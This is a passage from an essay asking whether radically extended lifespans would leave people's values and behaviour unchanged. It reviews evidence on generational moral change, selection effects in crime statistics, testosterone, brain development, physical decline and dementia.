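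A rich woman of 200 could easily afford to give away ten dollars, but she might have centuries of expenses ahead of her, which is a reason to save that no pensioner has now. A short time horizon may itself make people more generous. The stakes in these dictator games are also tiny. None has tested whether people who freely give away money they have plenty of would also risk something they can't replace, as a ruler risks his power by allowing a fair election.

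### Would fewer funerals slow moral change?

If adults seldom revise their values, a society's values must change partly because people die and others grow up. *Atlas of European Values*, an article about a large European survey project in Tilburg University's newspaper, Univers, reports that most people give virtually the same answers on moral issues throughout their lives, and that the greatest changes come between generations. This reasoning underlies an objection to life extension that concerns whole populations, including the people a ruler depends on.

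The argument needs four premises: people's moral views are mostly fixed early, societies improve morally in large part because new generations replace old ones, longer lives would slow that replacement, and present-day morality contains serious mistakes. If all four are true, life extension would leave those mistakes in place for longer.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a country has equal numbers of adults at every age from 20 to 80, and all of them accept some cruel practice. From this year on, everyone who turns 20 rejects it, and nobody ever changes their mind. Opponents will become the majority in 30 years. If adults live to 500 and the population stays the same size, it will take 240 years.

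The bioethicist Christopher Gyngell, writing with a colleague in The Conversation, argues that even people whose minds stayed sharp would be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret information in ways that support their existing beliefs. In a long-lived society, people who formed their moral views more than a century earlier would still be in positions of power. Gyngell worries most about moral catastrophes nobody has noticed yet. Past societies thought slavery was acceptable, and it would be surprising if ours had got everything right. Green, in *Radical Life Extension*, supposes that if people born 500 or 1,000 years ago were still alive, slavery and votes for women would still be open questions.

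Science provides the best-known test of whether deaths make room for new ideas. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while other researchers published about 8 per cent more. The other researchers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

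This supports part of the argument, but not the part about fixed minds. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive, whether or not the leader would have listened. The leader's position held them back, and a young body would help a leader keep that position. Outsiders might also have entered the field if the leader had retired or moved to another subject. Rules on how long anyone may hold a post could therefore do some of what mortality does now, at least where someone can enforce them.

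The premise about generational replacement is the weakest. American support for same-sex marriage rose steeply between 1988 and 2010, and the sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise came from people changing their minds and a smaller part from the replacement of older generations. Kiley and Vaisey's finding that lasting change is more common on high-profile issues supports this. Green's examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. All-male parliaments and electorates gave women the vote, and most of those men had grown up in countries where women didn't have it. American slavery ended because slaveholders lost a war, not because they died out.

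Older people may have changed their minds partly because younger people pressed them to. Many people first reconsidered their views on homosexuality when a child or grandchild came out. In a society with very few young people, attitudes might therefore change even more slowly than generational replacement alone would predict. But the same-sex marriage case shows that millions of adults can revise a moral view within about twenty years, far less than the 240 years in the model.

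Generational replacement also brings changes that have little to do with progress. In the Dutch panel, generations differed most clearly in hedonism, with younger ones caring more about pleasure and comfort. Leijen and colleagues found no change in any generation's hedonism over the 12 years. If this continues, Dutch society will become more pleasure-seeking as its older members die, and it isn't obvious that this would correct any moral mistake. Slower replacement would delay the loss of good values as well as bad ones. Green accepts this. He calls life extension inherently conservative, says that isn't necessarily bad, and notes that stasis suits people who are content and harms those whose circumstances are worse.

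Defenders of life extension reply that treatment would rejuvenate the mind along with the body. Fight Aging!'s *Opposing the Argument that Increased Longevity Will Slow Progress* argues that frailty and disability, rather than choice, narrow old people's lives. It also makes the fair point that leaders, fashions and opinions already turn over much faster than people do, as happened with opinion on same-sex marriage. The argument about frailty would help their case if people became inflexible mainly in old age, but in the Dutch panel most of the slowing had happened by middle age. Universalism and stimulation changed roughly a third as much in people who were about 54 at the start, long before most of them were frail, as in those who were about 21.

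A treatment that repaired the damage of old age would therefore probably leave most of this settling in place. If the settling comes from brain development in the twenties and thirties, keeping the brain as it was at 20 might prevent some of it, but the person would then remain as open to worse values as to better ones. If it comes from having already heard the arguments and reached a conclusion, a younger brain won't undo it. A person of 200 could have a quick, curious mind and the body of a 25-year-old, and still think about strangers much as she did at 40.

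## Selection: deaths, imprisonment and dropout

Deaths can also make a group seem to mellow when its members haven't, if the worst-behaved tend to die sooner. Imagine 1,000 people whose habits stay fixed for life. Two hundred of them each commit one offence a year and have a 3 per cent chance of dying in any year. The other 800 each commit one offence every ten years and have a 1 per cent chance of dying in any year.

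| | Frequent offenders alive | Occasional offenders alive | Offences a year per living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 0.28 |
| After 40 years | 59 | 535 | 0.19 |

The average falls by about a third, even though no survivor's behavior has changed. If life extension prevented the deaths, the average would stay at 0.28 however long these people lived.

A researcher who worked only from police files would find an even larger fall, because people who have died look the same in those files as people who have given up crime. The survivors commit about 113 offences a year between them, which is 0.11 for each of the 1,000 names on the original list.

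### Early deaths among offenders

Offenders tend to die earlier than other people. *Relative Mortality among Criminals in Norway* (Skardhamar and Skirbekk, 2013) used records on all 2.9 million Norwegians aged 15 to 69. People with a criminal record from the 1990s were twice as likely to die between 2000 and 2008 as people of the same age without one. For men who had been to prison and had a record of using or possessing drugs, the risk was almost 12 times as high. *Adolescent criminality* reports on Swedish men with and without a criminal record before conscription. By the end of the follow-up, 21 per cent of those with a violent offence had died, compared with 13 per cent of other offenders and 5 per cent of men with no record.

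The Boston reform-school boys fit this pattern. According to *Delinquency and Mortality*, 42 per cent of the delinquents (201 of 475) had died by age 65, compared with 27 per cent of the matched boys. The paper also ranks the boys in both groups by how much misbehaviour they, their parents and their teachers had reported. By 65, 51 per cent of the worst-behaved boys had died, as had 23 per cent of those with no reported misbehaviour.

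These differences are large enough to distort a comparison between offenders and everyone else. They distort the apparent decline in offending among offenders less, because that distortion depends on which offenders die. Among the Boston delinquents, only alcohol abuse was clearly related to early death. Neither the amount of boyhood misbehaviour nor adult arrests made a clear difference after accounting for drinking.

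In the London study, Skinner, Farrington and Jolliffe (2021), in *Criminal careers and early death*, compared 54 men who died by 65 with 332 who had neither died nor emigrated. Chronic offenders and men who had started young tended to die early, but the length of a man's criminal career was only weakly related to early death. (An early death also cuts a career short, which could hide a stronger link.)

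The causes of death matter for life extension. In Boston, 78 more delinquents than comparison boys died, and 42 of those extra deaths were from natural causes between the ages of 40 and 65. Heart disease killed more of the delinquents, though cancer did not. A treatment that stopped ageing would presumably prevent many of these natural deaths and keep those men in the population. In Sweden, by contrast, about three-quarters of the difference in deaths between violent offenders and men with no record came from suicide, accidents, alcohol and drugs, and having a young body does little to prevent most of those deaths.

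Selection would therefore continue for centuries in a society where nobody aged. If the 200 frequent offenders in the example had a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of death from such causes, and the other 800 had a 0.1 per cent risk, about 45 of the first group and 485 of the second would be alive after 500 years. The average would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.18. A historian of that society might conclude that people grow gentler over the centuries, even though no individual had changed. However, reckless people who were well protected might survive as long as anyone else.

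### Time behind bars

A burglar who breaks into ten houses a year when free, but spends half of this year in jail, will commit five burglaries this year. If judges give him longer sentences as his record grows, he will seem to be slowing down. Researchers can correct for this by dividing a man's offences by the amount of time he was free.

Correcting for time in custody can make a large difference. Sampson and Laub describe a California sample in which Alex Piquero and colleagues found that 92 per cent of the offenders seemed to be desisting by their late twenties. The figure fell to 72 per cent when the researchers counted time in custody, because a fifth of the sample had looked reformed only because they were so often locked up. Offending while free still fell for a large majority.

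Eggleston, Laub and Sampson (2004), in *Methodological Sensitivities to Latent Class Analysis of Long-Term Criminal Trajectories*, added custody and death records to the data on the Boston delinquents. The additions changed the estimated paths of offending, sometimes considerably, and mattered most for the men who offended most. The evidence of decline is therefore least reliable for this group, whose decline would be the most reassuring.

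Dutch sentences were much shorter. In *Crime over the Life Span*, Blokland (2005) studied the conviction records of about 4,000 people tried in Dutch courts in 1977. Their average time in custody peaked at age 22, at under five days a year. But those who went to prison spent longer there as they got older, so figures not corrected for time in custody would exaggerate the decline in offending in later life.

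After adjustment for time in custody, most of the Dutch offenders still showed the usual rise and fall in convictions, or had hardly any. The exception was a group of about 1.4 per cent, whose conviction rate peaked at 43 and who had averaged more than a hundred convictions each by age 62. Blokland concludes, contrary to Laub and Sampson, that desistance is not equally inevitable for everyone, although even this group eventually slowed down.

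Between the ages of 48 and 62, simple theft, such as shoplifting and pickpocketing, accounted for more than 60 per cent of these men's convictions, and violence for under 4 per cent. So a few people do keep committing crimes into late middle age, but they are a poor model for a persistently cruel ruler.

Dividing offences by time at liberty produces a rate that is little better than a guess for people who spend most of their lives in prison. A man who is free for two weeks in a year and commits one offence gets a rate of 26 a year, though nobody knows what he would have done in the other fifty weeks.

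### The careful live longer, but not the kind

Deaths can also distort studies of personality. *Personality and Mortality Risk* (McGeehan, Sutin and colleagues, 2025) pooled long-term studies of 569,859 people, of whom 43,851 died. Conscientious people and extraverts were less likely to die during the studies, and people high in neuroticism were more likely to. Agreeableness made no detectable difference. Early deaths should therefore make an ageing generation look more conscientious and less neurotic over time, but not more agreeable.

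The size of the distortion depends on how strongly a trait affects survival and on how many people have died. *Vital personality scores and healthy aging* cites an earlier meta-analysis that put the hazard ratio for conscientiousness at 0.87, meaning that at any given time the more conscientious person's risk of dying is 13 per cent lower. If that is the effect of one SD of conscientiousness, a standard approximation gives the rise in the survivors' average, in SDs:

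rise ≈ ln(hazard ratio) × ln(share still alive)

This comes to about 0.10 SD when half a generation has died, and about 0.22 SD when four-fifths have. For comparison, Wright and colleagues found that conscientiousness was 0.48 SD higher at 90 than at 15. Deaths could account for much of such a gap in a survey that compared 90-year-olds with teenagers. The link may also be stronger for some causes of death. *Personality and cardiovascular mortality risk*, which covers 43,027 people, found a ratio of 0.82 per SD for coronary heart disease.

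But the gains that psychologists call maturation come mostly in the twenties and thirties, when few people die. If 3 per cent of a generation died between 20 and 40, the survivors' average would rise by about 0.004 SD, a negligible amount. Selective death can't explain why conscientiousness falls after 60 either, since it pushes the average up.

Over centuries these small effects could add up. As careless people died in accidents, an unageing population might come to consist largely of careful people without becoming any more considerate. It is hard to say how far this would go. McGeehan and colleagues found that the link between conscientiousness and survival weakened when researchers adjusted for health-related factors, so some of the advantage of being careful may come from avoiding diseases that a treatment for ageing would prevent.

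### People who stop answering

Many people drop out of long-running surveys for reasons other than death. Saw and Kapteyn (2025), in *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context*, analysed two American studies that surveyed the same people online at least once a month. Less conscientious people missed more surveys, as one would expect, since answering on time takes self-discipline. If such people eventually leave for good, the average conscientiousness of those who remain will rise, and a careless analyst could mistake this for maturation.

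The relationship between agreeableness and dropout varies across studies. In the American studies, more agreeable people were somewhat more likely to miss surveys, and earlier research that Saw and Kapteyn review found that people who dropped out of a Dutch panel were more agreeable than those who stayed. In a Swedish study of retirement, less agreeable people were more likely to leave. Dropout could therefore hide a rise in agreeableness in one country and create a false one in another.

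Researchers usually correct for dropout by weighting the participants who remain, so if half of the young men leave a survey, each young man who stays counts twice. This works only if the men who stayed resemble the men who left. Weights based on age, sex and education can't make up for the loss of people who quit because they were impatient, and Saw and Kapteyn cite several studies in which such adjustments left some bias. The Dutch study of values that kept only the 24 per cent of participants who answered every time is particularly vulnerable to this problem.

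People who stay in a study may still report fewer of their crimes over time. Someone who admits to a theft in one interview may face many further questions about it, and may find it easier to say no the next year. To check, researchers can compare people of the same age who have been interviewed a different number of times. If 16-year-olds in their third interview admit to fewer crimes than 16-year-olds in their first, interview fatigue is a likely reason.

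*Using Longitudinal Self-Report Data to Study the Age–Crime Relationship* (2018) made comparisons of this kind in a large American survey of people who were teenagers in 1997. The distortion was much smaller than in an older survey and affected only some of the questions. The arrest figures showed no sign of it. So fatigue probably exaggerates the decline in self-reported crime somewhat but is unlikely to have created it.

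### How much of the decline is real

The best protection against selection is to compare each person with their own past. In the example of the 1,000 people, this comparison would show no mellowing, because every survivor offended exactly as often as 40 years earlier.

Sampson and Laub similarly censored each of the Boston men at death, removing him from the calculation so that he was not counted afterwards as a man with no arrests. They still found a decline. It also appeared among the 46 men who had offended in every period of life. Early deaths can't explain the decline in that group, because a man had to survive into the last period to be included.

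This method can't show what the dead would have done. Perhaps the men who drank themselves to death at 45 would still have been fighting at 65. If so, the survivors' records understate how much offending there would be if such men lived on. The researchers also could not establish whether 35 of the 475 delinquents were alive at 60. They accepted a recent arrest as one form of proof that a man was alive, so the missing men, almost by definition, had no recent arrests. Any of them who had died unrecorded or moved abroad would look reformed.

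A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows how much this could matter. Among the men not known to have died, about 12 per cent, or roughly 33 men, were arrested in their sixties. If all 201 dead men and all 35 missing men had also been arrested in their sixties, the share would be 57 per cent, still far below the 84 per cent arrested between 17 and 24. That assumption is far too pessimistic, since most of the survivors were not arrested in their sixties, so the true effect must be much smaller.

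The Dutch figures also show that deaths were too few to produce an age-crime curve. About 20 per cent of the most persistent offenders had died by 2002, compared with 10 per cent of those with only one or two convictions. If every group had kept offending at a constant rate, these deaths alone would have lowered the survivors' average offending rate by about 5 per cent.

Selection therefore explains only a small part of the fall in recorded crime among men followed for decades. Custody matters more than death, at least in the United States. Following the same men doesn't reveal crimes that nobody records. A man who moved from robbery to frauds that his victims never noticed would be arrested less often while doing no less harm.

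### Who would get longer lives first

Life extension could create its own selection effect. If the treatment were expensive at first, rich and powerful people, who may differ from the average person in character and circumstances, would get it long before everyone else.

Nobody can yet study the recipients, but there is good evidence on the personalities of successful people. Wright and Jackson (2023), in *Do Changes in Personality Predict Life Outcomes?*, review research showing that extraverts tend to gain higher social status and that conscientious people do better at work. In the same review, agreeableness goes with volunteering and happier relationships. The first people to live for centuries would therefore probably be more outgoing and hard-working than average, with no particular reason to be kinder. (Reaching political power involves further filters.)

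Population averages would then contain very little information about them. If one person in a thousand received the treatment, and each became 2 SD less agreeable over the following century, the national average would fall by 0.002 SD. No survey could detect that, even though those people would have changed enormously and might be governing the country.

The average could also mislead in the opposite direction. As the price of treatment fell, ordinary people would join the long-lived, and the typical 150-year-old would become less like a billionaire. Someone comparing surveys taken a few decades apart might conclude that very long life makes people humbler, even though the early recipients had not changed.

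## Hormones, brain development and physical decline

Early deaths and prison terms account for only a small part of the fall in offending with age, so most of it must come from changes in the men themselves or in their lives. Some of those changes may be physical. If older men are calmer because they have less testosterone, have fully developed brains or tire easily, a treatment that made their bodies young again might also make them quick-tempered again.

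### Testosterone levels by age

The popular explanation for mellowing is that men have the most testosterone when they are young and then gradually lose it. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, by Geniole, Bird and colleagues, begins with a mid-nineteenth-century experiment by a researcher called Berthold. He removed the testes of young male chickens, which then grew up without the usual aggression. When he did the same to other chickens but gave them a testis from another bird, they behaved like normal cockerels.

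Men don't lose testosterone in a similar way. *A Validated Age-Related Normative Model for Male Total Testosterone Shows Increasing Variance* (Kelsey, Li and colleagues, 2014) combined about 10,000 measurements from 13 studies of healthy males to estimate the typical level at each age.

| Age | Typical testosterone (nanomoles per litre) |
|---|---|
| 13 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 12.9 |
| 19 | 15.4 |
| 25 | 14.3 |
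| 30 | 13.6 |
| 40 | 13.0 |
| 60 | 13.0 |
| 80 | 13.2 |

These figures fit the rise in crime during adolescence much better than the fall afterwards. Testosterone drops by about 12 per cent between 19 and 30, but over roughly the same ages the violent felony arrest rate of Californians born between 1982 and 1986 fell by a third. The typical testosterone level doesn't fall at all after 40, and a man of 80 has about as much as a boy of 16. Yet the share of the Boston delinquents who got arrested fell from 44 per cent in their forties to 12 per cent in their sixties.

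Other research does find a decline in later life, though a slow one. According to *Late-Onset Hypogonadism as Primary Testicular Failure*, newer studies put it at about 0.5 per cent a year, with very little change in healthy men, and low levels in old age mostly accompany illness and obesity. *Male sex hormones, aging, and inflammation* gives figures that fit this. The level that only one man in twenty exceeds is 850 nanograms per decilitre at ages 19 to 39 and 839 at ages 80 to 99. The level that one man in twenty falls below drops much further, from 304 to 218. (All these figures are for total testosterone. The small part that circulates freely, without being attached to proteins, falls more steeply with age.)

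There may also be a cohort effect. *Understanding the Secular Decline in Testosterone* describes an analysis of 1,257 studies in which testosterone in men of the same age fell by 0.56 per cent with each calendar year. If men born later have less testosterone throughout their lives, today's 80-year-olds started with more than today's 20-year-olds, and comparing the two groups understates how much testosterone falls with age. But this would add only about six percentage points to the fall between ages 19 and 30.

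### How closely testosterone and aggression go together

Geniole and colleagues pooled the research on testosterone and human aggression. Among men, the correlation between usual testosterone level and aggression was 0.07, so testosterone level accounts for about half a per cent of the differences in aggression. Among women, the correlation was almost zero.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much calmer men should become as their testosterone falls. The drop between 19 and 40 is about 0.45 SD, measured on a logarithmic scale because a few men have very high levels. If the correlation reflects cause and effect, then:

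predicted fall in aggression ≈ 0.07 × 0.45 SD ≈ 0.03 SD

Nobody would notice a change that small. The correlation was stronger in samples that included offenders, so the effect may be larger in the people who account for most recorded crime, but it would have to be many times larger to explain much of the age-crime curve.

Testosterone also rises and falls within hours, for instance during a contest. Geniole and colleagues found that these short-term changes correlated with men's aggression at 0.16, somewhat more strongly than usual levels did, although the difference could be due to chance. Many biologists think that the hormone surges in response to a challenge and prepares the animal to meet it. If so, a man's testosterone depends partly on how often somebody challenges him.

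Family life also affects testosterone. Lee Gettler and colleagues (2011) measured levels in 624 young men in the Philippines and tested them again more than four years later. Morning levels fell by about a quarter in men who had found a partner and become fathers between the tests, roughly twice the drop in men who stayed single and childless. Some of the decline that seems due to ageing may therefore result from settling down. A man with a permanently young body could have the same decline if he had children, and might lose the benefits of lower testosterone once they grew up.

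### What happens when men receive testosterone

Doctors can already restore youthful testosterone levels in older men. Snyder, Bhasin and colleagues (2016) gave testosterone gel or a placebo to 790 men aged 65 or over with low levels, and for a year the treated men had about as much testosterone as an ordinary man between 19 and 40. They had more sexual desire and more sex, and their mood was slightly better, but they didn't report more vitality. In a much larger trial of men aged 45 to 80, described in *Depressive Syndromes in Men with Hypogonadism in the TRAVERSE Trial* (2024), treatment slightly improved mood and energy.

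*The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* reports that in smaller trials, testosterone replacement did not make men more aggressive, whether researchers asked the men or their partners. In one trial, men with low testosterone who received weekly injections for eight weeks became less angry and less tired. But the evidence for the oldest men is very limited, since the trial that the review cites for men over 70 had 11 participants.

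Studies of young men are a harder test because the doses are often far above normal. Chegeni, Pallesen and colleagues reviewed 12 placebo-controlled trials of testosterone and related steroids in *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* (2021). Men given the drugs rated themselves about 0.17 SD more aggressive, but other people's ratings of them showed no clear difference. This average excludes one unusual trial in which men given the placebo were the angriest, perhaps because they expected testosterone to make them angry.

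A small average effect can also hide strong reactions in a few people. Harrison Pope and colleagues (2000) gave 50 men weekly injections that raised their testosterone to about four times the normal level. Forty-two showed little psychological change, six became mildly hypomanic (unusually elated or irritable, but less severely than in mania) and two became markedly hypomanic. Geniole and colleagues discuss experiments in which a single dose of testosterone made men more aggressive only if they were impulsive or liked to dominate others. These results need to be replicated, but if they hold up, they are relevant to rulers, since people who dislike dominating others seldom compete for high office.

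A man's generosity probably reveals more about his values than his aggression does. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either a placebo or a dose of testosterone that typically raises levels of the hormone by 60 to 80 per cent. The men then made decisions involving real money. The dose had no detectable effect on their generosity, trust, willingness to compete or appetite for risk. When they could share ten dollars with a stranger, the men on testosterone gave an average of four cents less than the men on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

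*Testosterone Administration Induces a Red Shift in Democrats* (Alogaily, Zahedzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does report an effect on political attitudes, from an experiment that gave 136 American men testosterone or a placebo. Weakly committed Democrats who got testosterone felt warmer towards Republican presidential candidates, but strongly committed Democrats did not change, and neither did weakly or strongly committed Republicans. An effect that appears in only one subgroup of such a small sample is often a fluke.

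Giving a man of 80 the testosterone of a 25-year-old would probably renew his interest in sex and cheer him up a little, but it would be unlikely to make him much more violent or selfish. The evidence is fairly good for periods of up to a year, but no trial has lasted for decades.

### Lowering testosterone in sex offenders

Testosterone probably matters more for sexual offending than for any other kind of crime. Some countries offer sex offenders drugs that suppress the hormone, and several used to offer surgical castration. Reinhard Wille and Klaus Beier (1989) followed 99 West German men after voluntary castration, along with 35 men who had applied for the operation but never had it. Over an average of 11 years, 3 per cent of the castrated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 46 per cent of the others.

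The true effect is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Men who go through with castration are likely to be unusually determined to change, while some men in the comparison group had changed their minds or failed to get approval. Randomised trials would avoid this problem, but there are few. A 2015 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found only seven trials of drugs for sex offenders, with 138 participants in total, and drew no firm conclusion about whether the drugs prevent offences.

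A later Swedish trial shows more about what changes in the men. Valdemar Landgren and colleagues (2020) gave 52 men who had sought help for paedophilic disorder an injection of either a placebo or degarelix, which shuts down testosterone production within days. After two weeks, the men who got the drug were less preoccupied with sex and less attracted to children, but they had not become more empathetic or better at controlling themselves.

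This is close to a pure case of behaviour becoming safer without any improvement in values. A man who has lost the urge to abuse children is much less dangerous, even if he cares about them no more than before. Rejuvenation might make an ageing sex offender whose urges had faded dangerous again. Nobody has tested this, but the older men in the trial by Snyder and colleagues regained sexual desire along with their testosterone.

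Castration and drugs like degarelix provide little evidence about mellowing in general, because they remove nearly all of a man's testosterone, while ageing from 19 to 40 removes about a sixth.

### The adolescent brain

Around 2008, Laurence Steinberg and other psychologists proposed that teenagers take risks because two parts of the brain mature at different speeds. At puberty, the circuits that respond to rewards become more sensitive, so excitement and the approval of friends feel especially good. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and restrain themselves, develops more slowly and doesn't catch up until the twenties. This dual systems model predicts that reckless behaviour peaks in the middle and late teens, then falls as the prefrontal cortex catches up.

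Questionnaires and behavioural tasks support the predicted timing. Steinberg and colleagues (2018) studied 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Sensation seeking was highest at about 19, while self-regulation was higher at each successive age until some point between 23 and 26, then levelled off. Margo Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game either alone or with friends present. Teenagers took many more risks when their friends were present, but adults over 24 did not.

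Other findings fit the model less well. Ivy Defoe and colleagues (2015) pooled laboratory studies of risk-taking and found that adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children did. Children rarely steal cars, probably because adults supervise them and they are too small to drive. The rise in real offending during adolescence may therefore be due as much to greater freedom as to brain development. Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2023) found that performance on tests of self-control and related abilities reaches adult levels between 18 and 20, which is too early to explain why offending keeps falling for decades.

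The age pattern of crime also varies more between countries than brain development plausibly could. Korean teenagers presumably have the same mismatch between reward-seeking and self-control as American ones, but arrests for assault in South Korea peak at ages 45 to 49. In the Pathways study of serious young offenders, the measures of psychological maturity together could explain at most a quarter of the drop in crime between ages 15 and 25. Brain development is probably a cause of the decline in recklessness in the late teens and early twenties, but a limited one.

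Experience could produce some of the same improvement. Daniel Romer, Valerie Reyna and Theodore Satterthwaite (2017) argue that much adolescent risk-taking is exploration by people who don't yet know the consequences. How people live may also affect how well their brains work. In the National Institute of Justice volume on desistance, Danielle Boisvert draws attention to how prison conditions affect mental functioning and the body's response to stress.

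### A brain held at 25 and a brain returned to 17

If the dual systems model is right, the age at which a treatment holds the brain would greatly affect a person's self-control. A 200-year-old with the brain of a 25-year-old would have nearly all the self-control that brain development provides, while someone held at 17 would have less and might be drawn to thrills for as long as the treatment lasted. Brain development does not end at exactly 25, however. Richard Bethlehem and colleagues (2022) combined more than 120,000 brain scans and found that the volume of white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, keeps growing until about 29.

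A treatment that rejuvenated an old person would probably not return the brain to adolescence, because ageing and development are different processes. Rejuvenation would mean repairing damage, such as clogged blood vessels and dying cells. During development, by contrast, the brain prunes unused connections and insulates others so that signals travel faster. To make a brain 17 again, someone would have to undo this work, and because memories are stored largely in the connections between brain cells, the person might lose much of what they had learned since. (A drug that made an adult brain more adaptable would be a milder version of the same thing.)

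Repairing the brain could still bring back some youthful habits. The brain's dopamine system, which helps motivate people to seek rewards, weakens gradually through adulthood. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2016) analysed choices that more than 25,000 people made in a smartphone gambling game. Older players were less willing than younger ones to gamble for a gain, but about equally willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The researchers think dopamine loss explains this pattern.

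That explanation is plausible, though the study compared different people at each age and did not measure their dopamine. If it is right, a rejuvenated 80-year-old might again find long shots tempting. They would take more risks to get what they wanted, even if their goals stayed the same, and that could be a serious change in a ruler with an army.

### Tired bodies and tired offenders

Offenders' own accounts give some support to the idea that they wear out. *Aging bodies and desistance from crime* (Sparkes and Day, 2016) draws on 98 hours of interviews with 16 people in England who had been to prison, mostly for violence, theft or drug dealing. They often talked about being tired, slowing down and feeling too old. Tom said his body felt "done in" and complained that a shoulder he had once dislocated hurt in the cold. John, who was still committing crimes, said he had stopped breaking into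 stately homes by his forties.

But Tom was 35, and Mark, who said it was time to hang up his boots, was 34. Richard Dodds and colleagues (2014) combined 12 British studies of grip strength and found that men's grip is strongest between the ages of 29 and 39. Tom and Mark had injuries and had lived hard for years, but age had not yet made them weak.

Much of what they called tiredness was weariness with the life they had led. Dean had spent 12 of the previous 20 years in prison and had nothing to show for it. Mark said people calm down as they get older and, for example, want to watch something about animals instead of a soap opera. A treatment could mend Tom's shoulder, but it wouldn't make Dean's 12 years seem better spent, though having centuries to make up for them might change how much he minds.

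Some interviewees judged their age by the people around them. Sam decided he was too old for prison when he saw how young the other prisoners were. If everyone looked 25, this kind of embarrassment might be rarer, unless long-lived societies developed new ideas about what a 90-year-old should have outgrown.

Several also felt younger than they were, because prison and heroin had kept them from the ordinary experiences of adulthood. Eliza described prison as a place where "time stands still". Ben, at 36, said he had only just grown up. Sparkes and Day interviewed too few people to establish how common this is, but the interviews suggest that living longer doesn't by itself bring maturity. A person could spend a century in circumstances that change as little as life in prison, and those circumstances might even be luxurious.

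Measurements of physical activity also don't support the idea that offending falls simply because people have less energy. Vijay Varma and colleagues (2017) analysed data from motion sensors worn by more than 12,000 Americans and found that 19-year-olds moved about as little as 60-year-olds. Activity rose somewhat during the twenties, when offending usually falls, and declined from about 35.

How people spend their evenings matters more for crime than how much they move. Teenagers spend much more time than adults with friends, with nothing planned and no one in charge. D. Wayne Osgood and colleagues (1996) followed more than 1,700 Americans between the ages of 18 and 26. People committed more crime when they spent more time this way, and changes in such routines accounted for a substantial part of the relationship between age and offending. This is good evidence that opportunity matters,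 at least in early adulthood. A young body makes late nights easier, but a rejuvenated person would be more likely to return to this routine, even with unchanged values, if they had also lost the job or family that ended it.

### Crimes that need strength and crimes that don't

Weakness is probably not the main reason crime declines with age, because people don't usually give up strenuous offences first. Shoplifting requires almost no strength, yet it is typical of teenagers. Assault requires more, but in South Korea it peaks thirty years later than theft. Fraud requires little strength and does peak late, but embezzlers also need a position of trust, which few people have at 19.

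Physical decline probably has more influence on which crimes older offenders choose. Sparkes and Day quote the criminologists Jeffery Ulmer and Darrell Steffensmeier, who point out that strength helps criminals protect themselves, enforce agreements and keep their associates in line. A 60-year-old drug dealer who can't frighten his younger rivals may have to stop dealing. Ulmer and Steffensmeier consider this only part of the explanation. The small group of persistent Dutch offenders described earlier were mostly committing simple thefts by their fifties, which suggests that people can become frail and still be willing to break the law.

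Strength might also affect what people feel entitled to do. Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2009) found that physically stronger men among American students got angry more easily and had been in more fights. They were also more likely to approve of using force, both in personal disputes and between countries. If strength causes these attitudes, a rejuvenated man might become more sympathetic to war. The study can't establish that strength is the cause, since men who like fighting may build muscle for that purpose.

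For most violent offenders, restored strength would remove one obstacle to offending, and it would matter most to those who had stopped because they were losing fights. It would matter less to people who can order others to be violent, such as dictators, whose physical decline has done little to protect their subjects except when it kept them from working.

### When an ageing brain causes offending

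Ageing can also make a law-abiding person start to offend. Frontotemporal dementia is a rare disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, often between the ages of 45 and 65. In its behavioural form, people lose their inhibitions and their concern for others, sometimes years before obvious memory problems appear.

Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) examined the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in California. They found behaviour during the illness that could have broken the law in 37 per cent of patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, compared with 8 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Theft, traffic offences, trespassing and unwanted sexual advances were among the most common types. The gap between the two diseases is large, although the percentages would probably be lower among all patients because specialist clinics see unusually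 difficult cases.

The patients often still know right from wrong. Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) interviewed people with frontotemporal dementia who had begun to steal, assault others or behave in similar ways. They knew what they had done was wrong and said they were sorry, but they did nothing about it and showed little concern for the consequences. It is hard to say whether their values had changed by the definition used here, because they could still say what was right but were no longer guided by it.

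A treatment that kept the brain healthy would prevent this disease, so restored youth would make some people less likely to offend. The evidence that the disease causes the behaviour is strong, because the offending usually starts late in life in people with no history of crime. Preventing these cases would barely change crime rates, but a single case in a powerful person could do great harm.

The risk would grow if a treatment worked better on the rest of the body than on the brain. About a third of Americans over 85 have Alzheimer's disease. A person whose heart and muscles stayed young while the brain aged normally would be very likely to develop some form of dementia long before age 200. Frailty now limits what most people with dementia can do, but this person would have the strength of a 25-year-old and might still hold the same job.

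## Experiments on time horizons and on deliberate personality change

A treatment that stopped ageing would give people more time as well as younger bodies. Researchers can't give people that extra time, but they can ask them to imagine having more or fewer years left and see what they choose. They can also test whether people can deliberately change their own personalities, and ask what they would change about themselves if it were easy.

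### Why older people might prefer their families

In the early 1990s the psychologist Laura Carstensen proposed that many differences between younger and older adults come from how much time they think they have left. *Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999) sets out this idea, known as socioemotional selectivity theory, which divides social goals into gaining knowledge and managing emotions. An evening with a stranger may be awkward, but the stranger could become a friend or employer. An evening with a sister is enjoyable straight away. The theory predicts that people will favour the sister more when time seems to be running out than when the future seems open-ended.

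*Future Time Perspective*, a commentary on this research, reports that people begin to feel their possibilities narrowing at about 50 and increasingly feel that time is running out by about 60. But their social circles shrink fastest in their thirties and forties. The commentary interprets this as a sign that time horizons shift gradually, though many people also have small children and little free time in those years.

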